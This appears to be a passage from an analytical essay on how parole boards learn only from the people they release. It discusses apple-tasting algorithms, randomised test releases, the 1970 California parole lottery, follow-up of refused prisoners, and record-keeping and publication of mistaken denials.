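If boards react strongly to visible failures, releases should fall after a notorious crime by someone on parole. In March 2013 a parolee murdered Tom Clements, the head of Colorado's prison department. The criminologist Jeffrey Lin later argued that the parole board became more conservative as a result, and pointed out that the number of people on parole fell between 2013 and 2015.

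Gaes and Laskorunsky (2022), in *Factors Affecting Colorado Parole Release Decisions*, tested the effect on release decisions more directly. They measured how long prisoners stayed in prison after first becoming eligible for parole, and compared the weekly averages for the 16 weeks before the murder with those for the 78 weeks after it. They found no significant change. If anything, waits fell by about 32 days immediately after the murder, but the margin of error was wide, and the true immediate change could have been anything from a drop of 88 days to a rise of 24. Another possible explanation for Lin's figures is that officials sent more parolees back to prison for breaking the rules.

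The measure also misses some denials, because a prisoner's wait enters the data only when he is released. If the board began to refuse people it would previously have released after a long wait, those waits would be missing from the averages for a time, and the averages would fall. The study is therefore good evidence against a large and sudden delay among the people the board released, but weaker evidence about those it kept refusing.

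Colorado's longer record does not fit a steady drift either. After adjusting for changes in the prison population, Gaes and Laskorunsky found that waits grew every year from 1995 to 2006, reaching an average of almost a year for prisoners with ordinary sentences. Waits then fell fairly steadily to about 150 days in 2020. A board becoming more cautious as failures accumulate could explain the rise but not the fall. The researchers could not explain why waits began to fall. They suggest that the risk assessment the board adopted in 2012 may have helped members justify releasing more people, but by then waits had been falling for six years.

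Releases can also increase after bad publicity, as in New York, where new commissioners and a much higher release rate followed the critical press coverage of 2016.

Releases have fallen in many other states. Sanders (2023), in *No Release*, found that only 7 of the 27 states surveyed had raised their approval rates since the pandemic began. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective* reports that nearly every state with discretionary parole now releases fewer people each year. Releases have fallen partly because boards are holding fewer hearings. Approval rates are a better sign of how strict a board is, but they can also fall because the mix of candidates has changed. If boards released the safest candidates early in the pandemic, for instance, the remaining candidates would have been harder cases. The drift model would predict a general decline, but the decline could have many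 other causes.

In Louisiana the cause was openly political. Governor Jeff Landry, who pushed for a crackdown on parole, said in a speech that released people "come back into the system again and again". WRKF (2026) compared this claim with the state's own figures, in which 22.2 percent of people released on parole reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those who served their full sentences. The gap does not prove that parole reduces crime, because the board had chosen whom to release. But the figures do show many successes that Landry left out. Because those outcomes were on the public record, missing data cannot explain the omission, and Louisiana is not a case of one-sided learning.

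Theory and laboratory experiments provide good support for the mechanism, but there is little direct evidence of how much it has affected real parole boards. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to know what commissioners believed about each type of prisoner over many years, and whether those beliefs became too pessimistic after chance failures.

### What can stop the drift

A board can partly protect itself by using its whole record instead of judging each year separately. Suppose the board that releases ten people of a type each year closes the type only when at least 40 percent of everyone it has ever released from that type have failed. A type with a 20 percent risk still has a 12 percent chance of closing in the first year, when the record is short. Closure becomes much less likely after a few successful years, so the chance that the type ever closes is only about 13 percent,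 compared with a 72 percent chance of closing within ten years under the earlier rule.

The board would also make fewer mistakes if it waited for more evidence before closing a type. If it released 50 people of a type before judging it, and closed the type only if 15 or more failed, it would wrongly close the 20 percent type about 6 percent of the time and correctly close the 40 percent type about 95 percent of the time. The drawback is that the board would release 50 people of the more dangerous type, about 20 of whom would fail, before it could close the type.

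Inconsistent decisions can also keep information coming in. Suppose a board stops releasing people of the 20 percent type after four failures in ten, but one of its panels ignores this and releases one such person a year. After ten years, about two of those ten people will have failed, bringing the whole record to about 6 failures in 20, or 30 percent. A few more years would probably bring it below the board's threshold. Denrell and March found that slow, imprecise or forgetful learning is less biased against risky and new options for much the same reason. They also pointed out that it makes people more likely to persist with options that really are bad. For example, a panel that ignores this closure may also ignore the closure of a dangerous type.

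Outside pressure can keep releases from falling to zero. In the model of a board that tightens after every failure, with everyone at a 10 percent risk, suppose that overcrowding makes the board add three releases a year. Releases will settle at 30 a year, where the three expected failures remove as many releases as overcrowding adds. That is still only half the number at the start. The level depends on how crowded the prisons are, which is unrelated to how dangerous the prisoners are.

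Courts and legislatures can also get old denials reconsidered. California's parole board may move a prisoner's next hearing to an earlier date, a power that a court discussed in *Vicks*. According to the state prison department's *Parole Grant Trends for Long-Term Offenders*, the board then set up a process for prisoners to request earlier hearings and began to look for suitable cases itself. It now advances over 1,000 hearings a year, and these are more likely to end in release. A new hearing gives the board a chance to release the person and see what happens, though the hearing itself does not show whether the earlier denial was mistaken.

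A risk model can start by underestimating risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 prisoners with identical files, the model put everyone's risk at 18 percent instead of 30. If the board followed that model with a threshold of 20 percent, it would release all 1,000, including those it had previously refused, and retraining on the results would raise the estimate to 30 percent.

With a threshold of 35 percent, the board would keep releasing them all, and its estimate would stay accurate. With the 20 percent threshold, it would now refuse everyone with that file, correctly by its own standard. But if the risk of such prisoners later dropped to 15 percent, perhaps because more of them had jobs to go to, the board would have no new outcomes from which to learn of the change.

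## Ways to find out about mistaken denials

If a parole board has stopped releasing a certain type of prisoner, it can find out how such prisoners behave after release by deliberately releasing a few of them. This would give the clearest evidence about mistaken denials, but it faces the strongest objections. Other methods don't require releasing anyone early, but they reveal less.

### Apple tasting

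Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied a learner that finds out the truth only about the cases it accepts. *Revisiting the Learnability of Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that examines apples one at a time and either tastes each one or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out that a discarded apple was good. The 2023 paper's other examples include predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, where tasting corresponds to release.

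Suppose prisoners come in many types, only one of which is safe to release. A board that learned the truth after every decision could start by refusing everyone and make only one mistake, because the first time it refused a prisoner of the safe type, it would discover the error and release that type from then on. With one-sided feedback, it would never discover the error and would keep refusing the safe type. Raman and colleagues show that for problems like this, the number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of cases, even with the best method.

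The standard remedy starts with a learner designed for full feedback. Whenever that learner would refuse someone, the board releases the person anyway with a small probability p. Suppose that with full feedback the learner would make at most A mistaken releases and B mistaken denials. With one-sided feedback, each of its B errors goes unnoticed until a test release exposes it, which takes about 1/p such cases on average. Over T cases, the test releases themselves cause at most pT failures. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

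A + B/p + pT

This bound is smallest when p = √(B/T), where it equals A + 2√(TB). With 10,000 cases and B = 25, the best p is 5 percent. The bound then allows for 500 mistaken denials and 500 failures among the test releases, in addition to A. Without test releases, the board could repeat the same mistaken denial thousands of times.

The formula weights both errors equally. If a failure does five times as much harm as a needless detention, the best p falls to about 2.2 percent. The formula also assumes that some rule the learner could find predicts every case perfectly, so one test exposes an error. Real prisoners with identical files can behave differently, but Raman and colleagues proved that learning is still possible in that case. The number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the excess per case shrinks towards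 zero.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, applied the method to parole. When their algorithm predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, it tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to release that person anyway and learn from the result. The chance of such a release falls as the predictions improve. Ensign and colleagues admit that this "might not be a tenable practical solution".

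### Rules that give everyone some chance

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) explains why a fixed cutoff can't correct itself. Many learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the data. If everyone above a strict cutoff does well, the rule makes no errors on the data, so the method doesn't lower the cutoff.

A simulated bank illustrates the problem of one-sided feedback. It first lends only to people above a chosen credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820. It then trains a model on their repayments and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70 percent. When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was practically useless, however much data the bank collected.

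One way to find mistaken denials is to use an *exploring policy*, a rule that gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. The policy can still accept everyone the model rates as safe and select at random only from the others. Because the decision-maker sets the chances, it knows how to weight the results. The random draw also prevents anything commissioners noticed at the interview from affecting who is selected, as it could in ordinary releases.

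### What a trial would cost

Suppose the invented board considers 1,000 candidates a year and refuses 300 low scorers. It now releases 30 of those 300 each year, chosen by lot. After three years it will have released 90 people whom it would otherwise have kept in prison.

| True risk of the 300 | Failures among the 90 | People not needlessly held | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13 or 14 | 76 or 77 | 7 points |
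| 30% | 27 | 63 | 9 points |
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 10 points |

If the mix of arrests resembled that of New York's parolees from 2012 to 2015, about three of the 13 or 14 failures would be arrests for violent felonies.

From the files alone, the number of mistaken denials among these low scorers could be anywhere from 0 to 300 a year. If 15 percent of the 90 people released in the trial failed, the estimate would be 255 a year, give or take about 22. A board that believed these people had a 30 percent risk would then know it was wrong. But a result of 15 percent, give or take 7 points, is too imprecise to show whether the risk is above or below a threshold of 17 percent. Distinguishing 15 percent from 17 percent would take about 1,200 releases, or 40 years at the trial's rate.

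The trial is also slow. With a three-year follow-up, the last results would arrive six years after the trial began. Doctors can stop a drug trial when early patients do badly, but the board would have released all 90 people before the first 30 had completed their three years.

Leaving aside what the board learns, whether the trial does more harm than good depends on the risk it is meant to measure. If the true risk is 15 percent, the releases do more good than harm as long as a failure is less than 5.7 times as bad as a needless detention. If the true risk is 30 percent, a failure must be less than 2.3 times as bad.

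### A lottery in California

*Time Served in Prison and Parole Outcome* (Berecochea and Jaman, 1981) describes an experiment in which a parole board let prisoners be chosen at random for early release. Between March and August 1970, 2,282 men in California received parole dates that were at least six months away. The board excluded 972 of them, and researchers used a table of random numbers to assign the other 1,310 to leave either six months early or on schedule. Some men later dropped out, for instance because they lost their parole dates, which left 564 in the early group and 574 in the other.

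Within two years, 26.8 percent of the early group and 22.5 percent of the others had returned to prison. Berecochea and Jaman concluded that the state could cut prison terms by six months without affecting reoffending. Their conclusion is stronger than the figures support. The difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so early release could have raised the return rate by as much as 9 points. On a broader measure, 53 percent of the early group had a "favorable" outcome after two years, compared with 61 percent of the others, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

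The experiment shows that a board can accept a lottery, but it did not test denials, because every man in it already had a parole date. The board also excluded anyone convicted of first-degree murder and people it considered especially violent or likely to attract notoriety. Similar exclusions would spoil a trial of cautious overrides. In New York, many of the low scorers whom the board refuses are serving life sentences for murder, so a trial that excluded them would not test those refusals.

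### The dispute over random release

The best argument against a release lottery is probably that the prisoner gains while a stranger, who never agreed to take part, may suffer. Volunteers in a drug trial, by contrast, accept the risks themselves. A victim could also say, correctly, that the board had thought the attacker too dangerous to release.

Supporters reply that refusing release also harms people, and that the state inflicts this harm itself. At the time of the draw, nobody can name the future victims or the people who would be held needlessly. The police can later name many of the victims, but the number of people held needlessly can only be estimated, without identifying them. This difference would make the trial hard for a politician to defend, but it doesn't make the confinement less harmful.

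A person can accept all of this and still oppose the trial, believing that the state's duty to protect the public from people it thinks are dangerous outweighs its duty to avoid needless confinement. Doctors usually justify a randomised trial on the grounds that experts disagree about which treatment is better. Cautious overrides meet that condition to some extent, since the board's decision conflicts with the score. A lottery among high scorers, whom the board also considers risky, would be much harder to defend.

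The trial also treats similar prisoners differently. Of two men with the same file and the same score, one may be released and the other kept in prison because of a random number. The board could free all 300, so releases aren't scarce in the way that places at a popular school are, and the unequal treatment has to be justified by what the board learns. Most of the people who lose the draw would gain little from that knowledge. In New York, they would have another hearing within two years, before the first results were complete.

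Some supporters of randomisation answer that release already depends partly on chance. Judges in the same courthouse differ in strictness, and Meier, Levav and colleagues report in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* that Israeli judges deny parole more often the longer it has been since their last break. Planned randomisation would at least have known odds and produce usable evidence.

Ensign and colleagues similarly compare their weighted coin to the random assignment of judges. They note that the comparison fails when most judges would refuse the same people, such as those convicted of murder, because assigning the case to another judge rarely changes the result. The two also differ morally, because a strict judge gives reasons that a higher court can review and a random number does not. The present system is already arbitrary, which may be a reason to make it less so rather than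 more.

Kilbertus and colleagues reject complete randomisation, which would mean "releasing defendants by a coin flip", but leave open whether chance should play any part in criminal justice. They note that an exploring rule doesn't need randomness, since an official could accept every nth case. But if lawyers timed hearings to land on the right number, those cases would no longer represent the rest. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents the first widely applicable method for learning from one-sided feedback without randomness. It would address objections to the use of chance but not objections to the releases themselves, because any such method still has to accept some doubtful cases.

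The law may rule out a lottery. New York's statute requires a "reasonable probability" that the person will live lawfully, so a panel that doubts this can't release someone by lottery. Either the legislature would have to change the test, or the board would have to limit the lottery to people who met it but whom the panel was inclined to refuse.

### Following up everyone the board refused

Laqueur and Copus used existing records to check what happened to men who left prison after New York's board had refused them parole. A state could do the same every year for everyone its board refuses. This would mostly involve matching prison files to arrest files, so it would cost little compared with keeping people in prison. It would not require releasing anyone early, which victims might fear. Former prisoners might object to the state tracking them after their sentences ended, although researchers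 can work with files that omit names.

If 100 low scorers whom the invented board had refused left prison each year, three years would give 300 outcomes. At a 15 percent failure rate, the margin of error would be about 4 points, compared with 7 for the lottery. But the larger sample would measure how people behave after additional time in prison, not how they would have behaved if the board had released them.

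Kuziemko (2012) used quasi-experiments in Georgia and found that time in prison reduces the risk of reoffending. If that is generally true, people whom a board has refused will be safer after the additional time in prison than they would have been at the hearing. The California experiment is weak evidence of the same effect, since the early group returned to prison about 1.2 times as often as the others. If the same ratio applied here, a failure rate of 15 percent in the follow-up would mean about 18 percent at the hearing. With a threshold of 17 percent, that correction would change whether the refusals count as mistaken.

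The state could publish the results by how long people waited between refusal and release. If 16 percent fail after a wait of six months and 14 percent after 18 months, a straight line through those two figures gives 17 percent on the day of the hearing. People with short waits may differ from the others in ways that affect the line, but this estimate would be better than one that ignores the delay. No follow-up can include people serving life sentences whom the board never releases.

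### Reviewing denials as closely as failures

In England and Wales, a serious offence by someone on probation can lead to months of interviews and file reading. A parole board could give the same attention to a random sample of its denials.

The invented board has 61 failures and 660 denials a year. It could review all 61 failures, 61 of the denials and 61 successful releases. To avoid hindsight bias, reviewers would see each file as it stood before the decision, without knowing what the board decided or what happened next. They would record whether they would have released the person and which facts mattered. They would then compare their view with the board's written reasons.

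Suppose reviewers find that the board's reasons in 12 of the 61 denials, or about 20 percent, depend on claims that the file doesn't support. The share among all 660 denials would probably be between 10 and 30 percent, or about 66 to 198 denials. The reviewers might also find old arrests recorded under the wrong person, or denials that the board attributed to risk although the transcript covers only punishment.

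Reviewers can find that a denial was unjustified on the evidence available at the time, but they can't tell whether the person would have failed if released, so they can't identify a mistaken denial. They may also share the board's assumptions and so approve its errors.

Reviewing denials mainly requires staff time, and most of the opposition would probably come from the officials under review. Many probation staff in Ball and Moore's survey already complained of a culture of blame. Reviewing denials would add to the scrutiny, but officials could no longer avoid review simply by refusing release.

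### Recording every decision

Later studies depend on what officials record at the time. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* lists the minimum data needed to compare strict and lenient officials: the recorded facts about each person, the decision, the outcome where there is one, and who decided. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should distinguish between the prediction, the final decision and the outcome. An agency that keeps only the final decision can't later tell whether a bad result came from the score or from an official overriding it.

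For parole, a useful record would include:

- the score as the panel saw it, the version of the tool and the threshold, because an agency that updates its tool may be unable to reconstruct old scores
- each commissioner's vote, and how the case came to that panel
- the reason for any override, whether cautious or lenient, and whether it concerned risk or punishment
- anything important that the panel noticed at the interview but the file lacked
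- the date on which the person actually left prison, since some people who win parole don't leave

If commissioners wrote down what they noticed, researchers could test some of the factors that are otherwise missing from the data. For example, if panels often cite a lack of remorse, a researcher could check whether released people with that note fail more often than others with the same score.

Keeping such records takes a few minutes per case. Commissioners may object that published votes would expose them to personal blame if someone they released commits a crime, which could make them more cautious. An agency could reduce that risk by giving researchers a code for each commissioner instead of a name. Standard phrases are a harder problem, because a panel can copy the same reason into every denial.

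The European Union's AI Act will require some record-keeping. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including some systems that authorities use to assess a person's risk of reoffending. The duties for these uses are now due to apply from December 2027. A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically, and the authority that uses it must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The authority must also assign trained people to oversee the system, and they must be able to disregard or reverse its output.

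These duties would capture only part of a denial. A log would probably show that the system scored a certain prisoner on a certain day, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to include the board's decision, the reason for an override or the person's later conduct. If commissioners decide on paper or in separate software, the log may not show that they departed from the score. Six months is also far shorter than a three-year follow-up, so unless another law requires longer storage, an authority could delete a log before anyone knew how a release had turned out. The oversight duty protects the power to override but doesn't require anyone to check whether overrides improve decisions. A simple points table that officials add up by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

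### Publishing both errors

Boards and newspapers usually report only failures. A board could publish an estimate of its mistaken denials alongside them, with the range the data allow. The invented board's annual figures would look like this.

| | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among people released | 61 | Observed |
| Mistaken denials of low scorers | 255 (possible range 0 to 300) | Assumes the same failure rate as released low scorers |
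| Mistaken denials of high scorers | 216 (possible range 0 to 360) | Assumes the same failure rate as released high scorers |

The table is consistent with both 471 mistaken denials, which the board's critics would quote, and zero, which its defenders would point out is possible. The estimates therefore have to appear with their ranges and assumptions. A lottery or a follow-up study would narrow the ranges. The board should also count only denials based on risk. This gives it an incentive to relabel its reasons, but reviewing a sample of denials could help to detect relabeling.

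Victims' groups may object that the table compares actual crimes with estimated ones that never happened. Officials may fear that readers will treat every mistaken denial as misconduct.

Once the follow-up period has ended, a board can use its ordinary records to calculate how much its mistaken denials rose or fell from one year to the next. The subtraction rule used in experiments works here too, and it requires no estimate of missing outcomes. The invented board considered 1,000 candidates and released 279 people who did not fail. Suppose that the next year it considers another 1,000 and has 48 failures and 240 successful releases. A report on failures alone would show 13 fewer than the year before. But if the mix of candidates hasn't changed, the fall in successful releases from 279 to 240 means that the board made 39 more mistaken denials.
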